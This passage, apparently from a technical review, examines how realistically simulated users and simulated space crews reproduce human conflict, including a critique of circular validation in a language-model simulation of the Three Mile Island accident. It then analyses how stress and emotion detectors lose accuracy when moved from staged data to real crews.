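If the simulated engineer explained the whole quarrel in his first message, accepted the first suggestion and thanked the assistant, the assistant would have little reason to learn to ask what had happened earlier, and no practice at responding to someone who answers only "No". A real engineer could still be furious after 16 messages. If the simulated one always cheered up by the fourth, the assistant would also be rewarded for a recovery that would have happened whatever it said. It might learn to offer a solution at once and treat the first friendly reply as the end of the matter.

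Overgenerous ratings could make this worse. If the simulated engineer gives high marks to any warm reply, the assistant has no incentive to tell him that the meter shows the doctor took no extra water. Simulated users who fail to resolve quarrels that real people would resolve could instead teach the assistant that some quarrels are hopeless and that it should stop trying to help.

These are predictions, because Zhou, Seshadri, Bean and their colleagues all tested existing assistants. None of them trained an assistant on cooperative simulated users and then tried it with people.

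### Attempts to make simulated users more realistic

The simplest remedy is to prompt the model to behave more realistically. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the model expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its use of emotional words fell from 1.3% of messages to 0.7%, despite the instruction to show frustration. Its USI dropped from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. This test used one prompt and one model, so a better prompt might work, but correcting one habit can evidently distort others.

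Seshadri and colleagues had mixed results with a simpler instruction to limit polite phrases. The instruction reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indians, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user a name and city from a particular country reduced the error by 7.9 points for India and increased it by 8.6 for Kenya.

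Another approach is to train the simulator on what real users write. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models that simulate environments and users, describes one such simulator, UserLM. Its developers reversed the roles in 384,000 existing human conversations so that the model learned to write the person's side. When Zhou and colleagues tested it, its reactions to errors were fairly realistic (80.0), but its USI was only 62.0, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

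Zhou and colleagues tested three other models specially trained in human-like behaviour, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2. They suggest that such models have trouble following complicated role instructions. The models are all small, but size does not fully explain their scores. HumanLike-7B scored 59.8, while Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was adapted from, scored 69.5. The specially trained models learned from other kinds of conversation, so training on real customer-service exchanges might still help.

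Developers can also base each persona on a particular person. The simulators that Hoang and colleagues tested used profiles taken from the human conversations, but the simulated patients still recovered too fast. How the developer used the profile did matter. With six of the seven models, a method that organised the patient's beliefs, emotions and behaviour into a connected structure clearly outperformed one based on rules written by experts, and with the seventh the two methods performed almost equally well.

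Each of these remedies would require recordings of real crews. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to improve a simulator with one set of human conversations and evaluate it with another. Splitting a year's 16 HERA participants equally would leave only two crews for each purpose, and neither pair might have a serious quarrel.

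## Can simulated crews reproduce real conflict?

Simulated crews can produce arguments, rising tension and slow decisions, but there is little evidence that these arise for the same reasons or at the same times as in real crews. In two recent rule-based models of space crews, much of the conflict follows directly from numbers the researchers chose. Teams of language models rarely disagree over a shared task, but they express more anger than people do when their instructions put them in a dispute. The closest match to a real event comes from a simulation of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, but that simulation depended on a script and on a supervising program that corrected agents when they solved the problem too early.

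### Crews built from rules

In a rule-based simulated crew, each astronaut is a set of numbers, such as a stress level of 0.2, and formulas change those numbers as simulated time passes. Researchers call this agent-based modelling. The simulated astronauts don't speak, so a quarrel over water would appear only as a higher conflict score. This method lets a researcher simulate a long mission thousands of times and change one thing at a time.

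Pena, Chen and Roma (2025), in *Exploring team dynamics and performance in extended space missions using agent-based modeling*, simulated six astronauts on a 500-day Mars mission. Each astronaut has a score from 0 to 1 for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety). Every day, each one interacts with two crewmates chosen at random. Good interactions add support and bad ones add conflict. Two of the model's formulas are:

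Social stress = (conflict ÷ maximum conflict) × (1 − agreeableness) − (support ÷ maximum support) × agreeableness

Personality factor = neuroticism − 0.5 × conscientiousness

The model adds the personality factor to a weighted sum of social stress, workload, time pressure, fatigue and the strain of the surroundings, and keeps the total between 0 and 1. Performance is best at one level of stress and falls when stress is higher or lower.

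Suppose an engineer and a doctor each have half the maximum conflict and half the maximum support. If the engineer's agreeableness is 0.3, his social stress is 0.2. If the doctor's is 0.7, her social stress is −0.2, so her relationships make her calmer overall. The formula gives these results regardless of what they are quarrelling about.

The personality factor has an even larger effect. It is −0.225 for an astronaut with a conscientiousness of 0.85 and a neuroticism of 0.2, and +0.25 for one who scores 0.5 on both. That gap is almost half the stress scale, and it applies every day. Crews made up entirely of conscientious, calm astronauts finished with a stress level near 0.65, and crews of average astronauts finished near 0.85. The formula makes this result almost inevitable, so it is not evidence about real astronauts.

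In an analysis of 1,000 randomised runs, crews with varied personalities but identical roles finished with an average stress of 0.74. Crews with similar personalities averaged 0.84 if they shared the same role and 0.86 if they had different ones. No published formula directly lowers stress in varied crews. The upper limit on stress may explain the difference, because the calm members of a varied crew lower the average while the most stressed cannot go above 1. Running the model without the limit would test this, but Pena and colleagues do not report doing so.

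The size of the benefit is also uncertain. For the uniform crew with average personalities, the paper gives a final performance of 0.39 in one place, about 0.2 in another, and 0.42 to 0.47 for the individual members in a third. These figures may come from different random runs, but the gaps between them are larger than most of the gaps between crew types.

Pena and colleagues used published research on astronauts and analog crews to choose the starting values, such as high conscientiousness. They left validation against crew data to future work and acknowledge that their treatment of cohesion omits interpersonal conflict and leadership. Some of the rules would probably fail validation. The formula for sleep is 8 hours minus twice the amount by which stress exceeds 0.2, with a minimum of 4 hours. Stress cannot exceed 1, so even the most stressed astronaut gets 6.4 hours, and the model cannot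 reproduce the five-hour nights of HERA's sleep-restriction campaign.

Mars-500 had the same crew size as the model and a similar mission length. But the model could not have predicted that most of the Mars-500 crew's conflicts would be with mission control, because the simulated astronauts interact only with each other.

### A simulated Moon base

Vera, Berea and Kennedy (2026), in *Lunar base agent-based modeling*, simulated four astronauts for three months, two on the Moon and two on a station orbiting it. Each astronaut had one of four personality types: dominant, influential, steady or conscientious. The types come from DISC, a scheme for describing how people behave at work. The researchers assigned the types at random because they had no data on how common each one is among astronauts.

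When a dominant astronaut works with a steady one, or an influential astronaut with a conscientious one, tension rises by 0.05 and each one's capacity to cope falls by 0.05. Dominant and conscientious astronauts get on well, as do influential and steady ones, so working together has the opposite effect on them. If the engineer in the water quarrel were dominant and the doctor steady, 20 shared tasks would take them from no tension to the maximum, whether they argued or joked during those tasks, unless something else lowered it.

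Many of the model's physical values come from measurements, such as how much food ISS crews eat and how often their life-support equipment fails. The social values have much weaker support. The pairings come from a DISC manual, and Vera and colleagues say that new data could refine the step of 0.05.

Vera and colleagues compared their model's results with real crews. In two successive seasons in the 1990s, a team of scientists and engineers spent about 110 days crossing an Antarctic glacier basin with bulldozers and sleds, and filled in questionnaires about morale and tension. On a scale from 0 to 1, average tension was 0.26 in one season and 0.45 in the other. The model's average over 10,000 runs was 0.37. Vera and colleagues describe this as agreement, but individual runs covered the whole scale, and the model's average would have been about as close to almost any expedition with moderate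 tension.

A second comparison cannot count as a test. The model combines tension, coping and completed tasks into a workload score, which the researchers adjusted to fit ratings from people who ran a greenhouse in Antarctica:

Adjusted score = greenhouse average + (greenhouse spread ÷ model spread) × (score − model average)

After this adjustment, the simulated average was 60.4 and the greenhouse average was 60.0. The same formula could make unrelated data, such as tree heights, match the greenhouse ratings. Vera and colleagues nevertheless cite the calibration as support for the model's validity.

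The model's less expected results are more useful for judging its rules. When one astronaut died late in the mission, average tension was 45% lower than in the standard mission, probably because the death could break up a clashing pair and no published rule makes the survivors blame each other. Tension was also 27% lower when the crew had a 90% chance of unexpected work each day. The researchers do not explain why, though real emergencies may sometimes bring a crew together. A developer who used the model to generate training data would teach an assistant that a death in the crew lowers tension.

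Other results match observations of real crews but are weak evidence. Simulated tension rose by 39% when nobody replaced the original crew, which fits the growing conflict at Concordia. But any model in which irritation accumulates would also show tension rising.

### Teams played by language models

The agents in a language-model crew can argue about the water itself, because each one writes its character's remarks, as a simulated user does. The simulation therefore doesn't need a formula for tension, but the agents may not quarrel at all.

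In 2024, researchers who compared language models with human experts in a wargame complained of a "farcical harmony" in the models' simulated discussions. Later work suggests that this still happens when agents share a task. *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (Vijjini, Mysore and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to simulate groups of three to nine people in 96 set-ups. The groups brainstormed, made choices, negotiated or carried out a plan. Members had similar expertise in some groups and mixed expertise in others. GPT-5 then sorted every remark into categories such as giving information, agreeing, disagreeing and showing tension.

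Suggestions, information, opinions and agreement dominated the simulated conversations. Disagreement, tension and hostility were rare, and asking the group to negotiate did not increase them much. In one negotiation, seven people had to divide limited funds between health, culture, sport and other causes, which gave them good reasons to disagree. Whether the members had similar or different expertise made no significant difference. Contrary to most people's experience of committees, larger groups reached consensus more often in one of the three simulation methods.

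The study had no human groups for comparison, so it cannot show how much disagreement is missing. Human strangers planning a community fair may also argue very little. Labelling errors add some uncertainty, since a manual check found that GPT-5 had categorised about 84% of sampled remarks correctly. Still, the small effect of negotiation suggests that a simulated crew may not start quarrelling unless instructed to.

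Models behave very differently when they start in a dispute. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) used 248 conversations in which two people acted out an argument over a sports jersey bought online for a sick nephew. The buyer wanted a refund, the seller wanted a bad review removed, and each could demand an apology. Each of four language models then played both sides in 250 conversations, using a spread of personalities and priorities similar to that of the human participants.

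All four models expressed more anger than people did. On the study's measure, which adds up anger over the conversation, people averaged 0.29. GPT-4.1 came closest at about 0.47, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 0.65. The models' anger also varied less between conversations. Part of the gap may come from wording, because a program scored the anger from the text and models tend to spell out feelings that people leave unsaid.

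A model that resembled people in one aspect of conflict did not necessarily resemble them in others. Claude expressed the most anger, but its mix of strategies, such as appealing to facts or making threats, was by far the closest to the human mix. It almost never walked away from a negotiation, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 53% of its conversations. An assistant trained on simulated quarrels would therefore learn different things about how often angry people walk away, depending on which model generated them.

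GPT-4.1 took part in both studies, so a difference between models cannot explain why its agents were agreeable in one and angry in the other. The studies used different measures, but their different instructions are the more likely cause. Kwon and colleagues gave the agents conflicting accounts of a purchase and something to be angry about, whereas Vijjini and colleagues gave them jobs and a common task. A developer can evidently produce a quarrel by writing one into the prompt. That may be enough for practising how to respond to an angry person, but it doesn't help to predict when a crew will start to quarrel or which two members will be involved.

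Neither study covers the history behind a crew's quarrels. The people arguing about the jersey were acting and would not have to share a cabin for the next six months. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Three Mile Island as a test case

To check simulated teams against real emergencies, *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) had language models play the control-room crews in two nuclear accidents. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators misread the state of the reactor's cooling system and persisted in that mistake for about 138 minutes. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators continued a dangerous test under pressure from a senior engineer. Although a control room is not an isolated, confined and extreme environment, it also has a small crew, a clear hierarchy and faults that can kill.

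Three agents played named members of each crew. Their prompts set out what they knew, what they were responsible for, their rank, and how they tended to react under stress, including how readily they deferred to superiors. The simulation of Three Mile Island had 15 rounds, each representing about 10 minutes. At the start of each round, the program gave the agents the next events from the historical timeline. The agents then spoke in order of rank, most senior first.

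After each round, another language model, called the moderator, checked for behaviour that did not fit the character or the history. It sent hidden notes to steer agents back when they found the right diagnosis too soon, reasoned better than the real crew had, or, as junior operators, challenged a superior too firmly. At the end, another model scored the conversation.

In the Three Mile Island runs that passed all the researchers' criteria, the simulated crew took an average of 134.8 minutes to reach the right diagnosis or action. This differs from the historical delay by 2.3%, which Xiao and colleagues describe as near-historical accuracy. But only 10 of 23 valid Three Mile Island runs (43.5%) and 10 of 19 valid Chernobyl runs (52.6%) passed. The researchers excluded eight other runs because the scoring model had not returned a complete set of scores. If these counted as failures, the pass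 rates would be 33% and 50%.

The delay was between 130 and 140 minutes in every valid run, including those that failed, so it was not the reason for the failures. The simulation's design produced this consistency. The moderator's job included preventing an early diagnosis, and Xiao and colleagues report that agents found the answer much sooner in pilot runs without the moderator. The timeline was also fixed, so the plant would have kept deteriorating even if the agents had chosen the right remedy in the fifth round. The result shows that the agents could follow the history with help, but not that they would have taken as long on their own.

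This is circular validation, in which researchers test a simulation against facts that they also used to build or steer it. The problem affects some of the measures more than others:

| Measure | Historical value | All valid runs | How the set-up favoured a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, Three Mile Island | 138 minutes | 133.8 minutes on average | The moderator corrected early diagnoses |
| Concerns suppressed, both accidents | About 100% | 100% in every run | Prompts covered deference, and the moderator corrected juniors who challenged superiors |
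| Pressure passed down the ranks, Chernobyl | Yes | 19 of 19 runs | Same as above |
| Incorrect procedure, Three Mile Island | About 36% | 36.9% on average, from 0% to 100% | Less directly |
| Incorrect procedure, Chernobyl | 0% to 15% | 36.1% on average, from 0% to 100% | Less directly |

The simulation matched history most closely where the prompts and the moderator controlled it most. The two accidents had almost the same average share of incorrect procedure in simulation, although their historical shares were far apart. Every failed run failed on this measure.

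Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures to the scoring model because the failed conversations otherwise resembled the successful ones. They conclude that the true fidelity is probably higher than the pass rates suggest. That doesn't follow, because an unreliable scoring model can just as easily pass bad conversations. Human experts would have to score the same conversations to settle the question.

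The researchers also argue that the record remains a genuine interaction because the moderator's notes never appear in the conversation, and they compare the moderator to the unspoken pressures in a real control room. But a note changes what its recipient says in the next round, and the other agents respond to that. The moderator also has information about how the accident will end, which a real crew would not have. To measure the moderator's influence, the researchers would have to report scores on the same measures for a full set of runs without it.

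### When the model already knows the story

Even without a moderator, the models might have reproduced the accidents from memory. Official reports, books and films cover both accidents, and the models' training data probably included some of this material. The agents also had the operators' real names. The four limitations that Xiao and colleagues list do not include contamination, which is the presence of test material in the training data.

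The scoring model may have supplied one run's delay from memory of the historical event. Rounds last about 10 minutes, so delays should be 130 or 140 minutes. But the averages and spreads for the successful runs and for all valid runs are consistent with one run having a delay of exactly 138 minutes, the historical figure. This reconstruction is tentative because other combinations of delays are possible and the paper's average for the failed runs does not agree with its other two averages.

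A simple experiment could test whether the delay comes from the scenario's timeline or from the model's memory of the accident. The researchers could rename the plant and the operators, change the technical details, and move the decisive clue from about 130 minutes to 60. If the delay fell to about an hour, the timeline would be determining it. If it stayed near 135 minutes, the model would probably be recalling the accident. Neither result would show that the simulated crew made the mistake for the same reasons as the real crew.

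The study's best evidence is the set of corrections its moderator had to make. Without correction, the agents diagnosed the fault too early, changed their minds too readily when the evidence changed, and sometimes challenged their superiors when the real operators had not. In the Three Mile Island simulation, the corrections for overly rational behaviour clustered between rounds 9 and 12, when the evidence against the real crew's interpretation was strongest. Developers should therefore expect an uncorrected simulated crew to act more sensibly in a crisis than a real one would, much as simulated patients recover too quickly.

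### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use records that were not in the language model's training data and that its developers had not seen. Unpublished recordings and questionnaires from a recent habitat mission or polar winter would be suitable, provided the crew agreed. Mars-500 would be a poor choice for testing a language model because its results have been public since 2014 and may be in the training data. It could still be used to test a rule-based model, which is not trained on published papers, as long as the researchers did not adjust the rules to fit the results.

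The simulation should start with only information available before the mission, such as the crew's personalities, roles and work schedule. Outside events, such as a delayed supply flight, could be added on the day they happened. Anything the real crew caused would have to be left out. If the engineer stopped speaking to the doctor in month 4, the timeline should omit this so that the simulation has to predict it. A moderator could keep the agents in character, but it should not have access to records of what the real crew did.

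Before anyone opens the records, researchers should predict in writing how often conflict will occur, when it will peak, and whether it will be between crewmates or with mission control. They should also fix the number of runs and the definition of success. The historical record of Three Mile Island that Xiao and colleagues used includes pressure passing down two levels of rank, but only half of their successful runs reproduced any such pressure. They interpreted this as a sign that the simulation had correctly captured a less hierarchical crew. If they had fixed a prediction in advance, they would have had to count this result as a miss or explain beforehand why half was the right answer.

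The simulation should also have to be more accurate than a simple forecast. For the Three Mile Island delay, one could ask a language model how long the operators took, without simulating a crew. If it gave the historical figure, its answer would be closer than the simulation's. For a new crew, the simple forecast might be that conflict will occur as often as on earlier missions of the same kind.

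How the forecasts are scored matters because serious conflict is rare. Basner and colleagues recorded eight conflicts between crewmates in about 444 weekly questionnaires from Mars-500. Predicting "no conflict" for every man in every week would have been right at least 98% of the time but useless to a developer. A better score would reward a simulation for assigning higher odds of conflict to the weeks and people where it occurred. A simulation that could not do this better than the average rate from earlier crews might still produce realistic quarrels, but it would only be guessing when they happen and who is involved.

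## What goes wrong when an AI built on simulated data meets a real crew?

A system built on simulated data can fail with a real crew because the crew sounds different from the training data, because real crises are much rarer than staged ones, or because the same behaviour has come to mean something else. Researchers have often measured large losses in accuracy. A speech model trained on scripted acting identified only about half of the emotions in improvised scenes, and stress detectors built in the laboratory did little better than guessing when tested on nurses at work. None of these measurements comes from an isolated, confined and extreme environment, so the size of the loss for a real crew is unknown.

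### Three types of distribution shift

The system receives an input x, such as a minute of recorded speech, and has to work out y, such as whether the speaker is stressed. P(x) describes how often each kind of recording occurs, P(y) describes how common stress is, and P(y|x) describes how likely stress is given a particular recording. All three can differ between the simulation and the field.

A change in P(x) is a change in the inputs. Suppose a developer trains a monitor on rested volunteers, most of whom had lively voices, and eight months into a winter the whole crew speaks slowly and flatly. A flat voice may still indicate stress as often as it did among the few volunteers who spoke that way. But the training data included very few such voices, so the monitor's estimates are likely to be poor for most of the crew's speech.

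A change in P(y) means that outcomes become more or less frequent. Developers stage many crises because they need examples, while a real crew may go months without one. *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition* (Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers, 2021) faced this problem with calls to a French medical emergency line, where almost 80% of the callers' speech segments were neutral and only about 4.5% expressed fear. The researchers left out callers who had sounded neutral throughout, then balanced the rest so that each of four emotions made up a quarter of the training segments. This helps a model recognize fear, but it also leads the model to overestimate how common fear is.

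A change in P(y|x) means that the link between input and outcome changes. Silence at dinner in week one probably means that the crew is tired and calm, but in month six it may mean that two people have stopped speaking to each other. Training the monitor on more recordings from week one would only increase its confidence in the wrong interpretation of the later silence.

It can be hard to tell why a crew has gone quiet, even afterwards. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* counted calls between the SIRIUS-19 crew in Moscow and mission control. There were 320 in the first ten days and 34 in the last ten, although the average call lasted about two minutes in both periods. The researchers interpreted the drop as growing independence. A monitor that treated fewer calls as withdrawal would have raised an alarm about a crew that may have been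 coping well.

### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a stress detector gives an alarm in 90% of stressed cases (90% sensitivity) and stays silent in 90% of calm ones (90% specificity). Its developer tests it on 1,000 staged recordings, half of them from stressed people. It gives 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are correct.

In the field, only 20 of 1,000 recordings come from a stressed person. The detector catches 18 of them, but it also gives 98 false alarms on the 980 calm recordings. Only 18 of the 116 alarms are correct, or about 16%, although the detector works exactly as well as before. In general, if p is the share of cases in which someone is stressed:

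Share of alarms that are correct = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

If the detector checked each member of a crew of four once an hour for 16 hours a day, it would give about six false alarms and one correct alarm a day. Specificity would have to rise to about 98% for half of the alarms to be correct. A 2% rate of serious trouble is plausible, since the Mars-500 crew reported conflicts with one another at about that rate.

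A developer who knows the field rate can correct the probabilities that the detector reports. A recording that the detector gave a 90% chance of stress in the balanced test would then get about 16%. This correction assumes that stressed and calm people still sound as they did in the simulation, and it doesn't make the detector better at telling them apart. Whether 16% is high enough to raise an alarm depends on the response. A false alarm does little harm if someone is offered a cup of tea, but it could damage a person's career if they are reported to mission control.

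### From acted to spontaneous speech

Many collections of emotional speech consist of actors reading lines. *Test Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Dong, Jia and Dang, 2026) used IEMOCAP, a collection in which ten actors performed scripts and improvised. A model trained on the scripted scenes identified 51.3% of the emotions in the improvised ones, choosing between happiness, anger, sadness and neutral speech. Accuracy was 67.1% in another test, where the training data included both kinds of scene and the actors were different from those in the training data.

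The gap of about 16 points is only a rough measure of the loss, because the two tests used different training and test data. The loss may be larger with a real crew, since even the improvised emotions came from actors.

The researchers then tried 11 methods that adjust a model to new speech without labels. The best reached 51.5%, an improvement of 0.2 points, and the worst fell to 46.1%. Six of the methods make the model more certain of its answers, and these lowered average accuracy to 49.7%. Dong and colleagues suggest that such methods suit problems with one clear answer, whereas a person can sound both angry and sad.

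New voices are a separate cause of lost accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) re-tested seven published speech-emotion configurations on four speech collections. It reproduced the published accuracies when the same speakers appeared in training and testing, but accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points when the test speakers were new. The paper concludes that most of the published performance on acted speech comes from recognising the speaker. Speaker recognition explains little of the score where the drop was smallest, but a developer with recordings of 16 habitat volunteers should still keep some volunteers entirely out of training.

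Spontaneous speech is also difficult for models trained on it. In *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a speech model separately on 28 acted collections and seven from sources such as podcasts and television. They scored it with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100, counts both missed emotions and false detections, and weights each emotion equally. The average was 66.0 for the acted collections and 40.1 for the others. *ABHINAYA* (2025), an entry in a competition to recognise eight emotions in podcast speech, scored at most 44.0 even though the training set had 84,260 recordings. The organisers' baseline scored 32.9.

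Part of this difference comes from the labels. Most acted collections label each recording with the emotion the actor was told to express, whereas spontaneous collections use the emotion listeners thought they heard, and listeners often disagree. Developers would have the same difficulty labelling recordings of a real crew, so replacing actors with real crews would not remove all of the loss.

In the older emergency-call study, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues trained the same type of model separately on improvised IEMOCAP scenes and on real calls. Average accuracy across four emotions was 63% on the acted scenes and 45.6% on the calls. With only anger and neutral speech, it was 81.1% on the scenes and 76.9% on the calls, so a monitor that only has to detect anger may lose much less accuracy on real speech. The comparison is loose because the calls were in French, had poor sound quality and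 were divided into much shorter segments.

The same study gives a reason to expect astronauts to be harder to read than ordinary callers. Two people labelled the emotions independently. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.61 for callers but only 0.35 for the staff who answered. The study excluded the staff from its model because their job required them to show little emotion. A commander trained to sound calm on the radio probably resembles the staff more than the callers.

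Lall and Liu (2025), in *Dynamic Stress Detection*, are more optimistic. Their model considers how a speaker's emotions developed earlier in the recording, and they report that it generalised well to their own real-world dataset. One dataset from the model's developers is limited evidence, but the approach suits a crew whose quarrels build over days.

### From the laboratory to daily life

Stress detectors in wristbands often measure skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. Liu and Ning (2026), in *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection*, tested two types of model on five datasets. They scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. Three datasets came from tightly controlled laboratory experiments, one from simulated office work and one from driving on real roads. The results for the drivers show what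 happened when the training data came from elsewhere:

| Training data | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Other drivers | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Two laboratory datasets | 0.21 to 0.33 | 0.06 to 0.17 |
| One laboratory dataset and simulated office work | 0.25 to 0.37 | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| All four other datasets | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The simulated office work and driving datasets were each the best single source for the other. Desk work and driving have little in common, but both datasets recorded people continuously during everyday activity. This suggests that, for a crew assistant, recordings of volunteers doing a day's work in a habitat would be more useful than recordings of a short stress test.

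High laboratory scores poorly predicted how well models transferred between datasets. The highest scores came from WESAD, a dataset recorded while 15 people gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of a panel. Models trained and tested on WESAD scored about 0.75, but models trained on the other four datasets scored between 0.15 and 0.20 on it.

Kwon, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *When Wellness Stress Detection Enters Healthcare Workflows*, trained models on WESAD and a second laboratory dataset, then tested them on 15 hospital nurses at work. They measured how often a model gave a randomly chosen stressed period a higher score than a randomly chosen calm one, so a result of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Within WESAD, the result was about 0.88 for people the models had not been trained on. For the nurses, it was 0.54 to 0.56, and the 95% interval for the simpler model ran from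 0.42 to 0.66.

At its preset threshold, the simpler model flagged 58.3% of the stressed periods and 53.5% of the calm ones. If a crew were stressed 2% of the time, only about 2.2% of the alarms from a detector with these rates would occur during stress.

The nurses' data may be part of the problem, along with distribution shift. Models trained on some of the nurses and tested on others also did no better than guessing. The nurses rated their stress only occasionally and after the event, and a model cannot learn much from labels that are often wrong.

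The study also measured a change in P(y|x). In WESAD, people stood and spoke during the stressful task, so jerky wrist movement alone separated stress from calm with a score of 0.83. The score was 0.48 in the second laboratory experiment, where people mostly sat, and 0.59 among the nurses. Adding movement data improved the models within each dataset but made the simpler model transfer less well to all three. The study describes the link between movement and stress as reversing between experiments, although a score of 0.48 suggests that it disappeared.

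*Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?* (2025) found that no combination of measurements detected more than half of the anxious periods across datasets. *Predictive Modelling of Exam Outcomes Using Stress-Aware Learning from Wearable Biosignals* describes an older result, in which Hovsepian and colleagues detected 98% of stressed periods in the laboratory and reached 72% accuracy in daily life. Those are different measures, so performance did not necessarily fall by 26 points.

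### Importance weighting

A developer who has some unlabelled recordings from the field can try to correct for a change in P(x) by giving more weight to the simulated examples that resemble them. This is called importance weighting. The weight of an example is

w(x) = P_field(x) ÷ P_sim(x)

and the estimated error in the field is the weighted average of the errors in the simulation:

Estimated field error = (1 ÷ n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × errorᵢ

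Suppose 10% of simulated recordings contain flat speech, but 60% of field recordings do. Each flat recording gets a weight of 6 (60% / 10%) and each lively one a weight of 0.44 (40% / 90%). If the monitor is wrong about 30% of flat recordings and 5% of lively ones, its error rate is 7.5% in the simulation, but the weighted estimate for the field is 20%. The developer can use the same weights in training, so that mistakes on flat speech count for more. Developers usually don't know the true probabilities, so they often train a second model to tell simulated recordings from field ones and calculate the weights from its output.

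The method becomes unreliable when the simulation contains few examples of the field condition. If only two of the 1,000 recordings were flat, each would need a weight of 300, and together they would determine 60% of the estimate. The 1,000 recordings would then have an effective sample size of about six, using the common formula (Σw)² ÷ Σw². *Mandoline* (2021) describes the same problem in an experiment with artificial data, where a few examples received very high weights because the two datasets barely overlapped.

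If the simulation contained no flat speech, P_sim(x) would be zero and there would be no examples of it to weight. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, explain that standard importance weighting works when the training data cover every condition in the test, but not when they leave some out. Their extended version handles the uncovered conditions separately, using examples from the field. If a developer's volunteers never went a month without speaking to each other, the developer would still need labelled recordings of people who did.

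Importance weighting also assumes that P(y|x) stays the same. If silence meant calm in the simulation and hostility in the field, giving silent recordings more weight would strengthen the error. Kwon, Yoon and colleagues tried importance weighting and three other methods of adapting to unlabelled data. None of the four made the detectors usable with the nurses. The researchers reached the best score, 0.574, only by choosing the settings that worked best on the nurses' own labels.

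### Missing data and crews that know they are monitored

Wearable sensors often fail to produce usable data outside the laboratory. In *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (2025), 38.9% of minutes had a pulse signal too noisy to measure heart rate variability reliably. Exercise, water and a loose strap can interfere with the signal.

Gaps like these are misleading if they occur more often when someone is upset, rather than at random. Suppose an engineer is stressed for 100 of 1,000 minutes, and the recording is missing for 60% of her stressed minutes, because she takes off the wristband, but for only 10% of her calm ones. The remaining data show stress in 4.7% of minutes instead of 10%. A developer who dropped the missing minutes would conclude that she was stressed less than half as often as she was. At Concordia, some people did remove their sensors while withdrawing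 from the others.

The monitor could treat a gap as a warning sign, since in this example she was stressed in 40% of the missing minutes. But it would have to learn what gaps mean from the simulation. If volunteers in a habitat mostly took off their wristbands to shower, the monitor would learn that a gap is harmless.

People may also change their behaviour because they know a system is listening. Monitoring the sound of a voice is one way to limit this. *Assessment of the Psychophysiological State of Female Operators Under Simulated Microgravity* argues that speakers have less conscious control over acoustic features than over what they say. Shved and colleagues found that some acoustic changes were related to anxiety in their 14-day crew. However, crew members can still avoid the microphone.

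An AI monitor's own alarms can make silence a less reliable sign that a crew is getting along. Suppose the monitor detects the engineer and the doctor arguing in the galley and alerts mission control, which calls them both about it. They may have their next argument in a storage room. The monitor then records a quiet galley, and if its developers retrain it on those recordings, it learns to treat a quiet galley as a sign that all is well.

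A successful alarm can also corrupt the training data. If the assistant detects tension between two crew members and persuades them to take a break, they may never quarrel. The log will show an alarm followed by a peaceful evening, which looks like a false alarm. Retraining on that log would make the assistant less likely to warn the crew next time. To prevent this, the developers would have to record what the assistant did after each alarm and not count every peaceful outcome as a false alarm.

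These effects are plausible, but the removal of sensors at Concordia is only indirect evidence for them. A stronger test would compare similar crews with and without a monitor that can report crew members.

### Updating a system far from Earth

On Earth, a developer who notices such a failure can collect new data, correct the model and check the results. With a crew on Mars, a 20-minute radio delay would make each of these steps harder, although updates could still reach the crew.

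The developers first need to find out that the monitor is making mistakes. Sound recorded at a common quality (16,000 samples a second, two bytes each) takes up about 115 megabytes an hour. Recording four people separately for 16 hours a day would produce more than 7 gigabytes a day before compression, and the crew might not want anyone on Earth to hear the recordings. Sending only the monitor's conclusions would reduce the amount of data and protect the crew's privacy. But if the monitor mistakes hostility for calm, the developers will receive only a report that the crew is calm.

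They would then have to test the correction, probably on the same simulated data that had failed to reveal the fault. If the new version misbehaved during a quarrel, nobody on Earth could intervene for at least 40 minutes, or at all during a blackout like the two-week one simulated in CHAPEA. The crew would therefore need the previous version on board and a simple way to return to it or turn the assistant off.

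The system could instead learn on board. It would adapt faster, but it would also be most exposed to feedback from its own alarms, and no independent person would check what it had learned.

### Varied scenarios, personal baselines and abstaining

One way to prepare a system is to train it on more varied scenarios. *Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning* supports this approach. The researchers recorded heart signals from 127 people under six kinds of mental stress and during a range of everyday activities. When they left one kind of stress out of training, their models could still detect it. A monitor trained on staged fires, arguments and equipment failures might therefore detect the stress of a medical emergency, even if its training included none.

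That experiment changed only the source of stress. When the setting and the people change too, adding data helps less reliably. Liu and Ning found that training on all four other datasets gave worse results than training on the best single one, and that adding a second dataset sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Thousands of extra conversations with overly cooperative simulated users would help even less if none of those users ever refused to talk.

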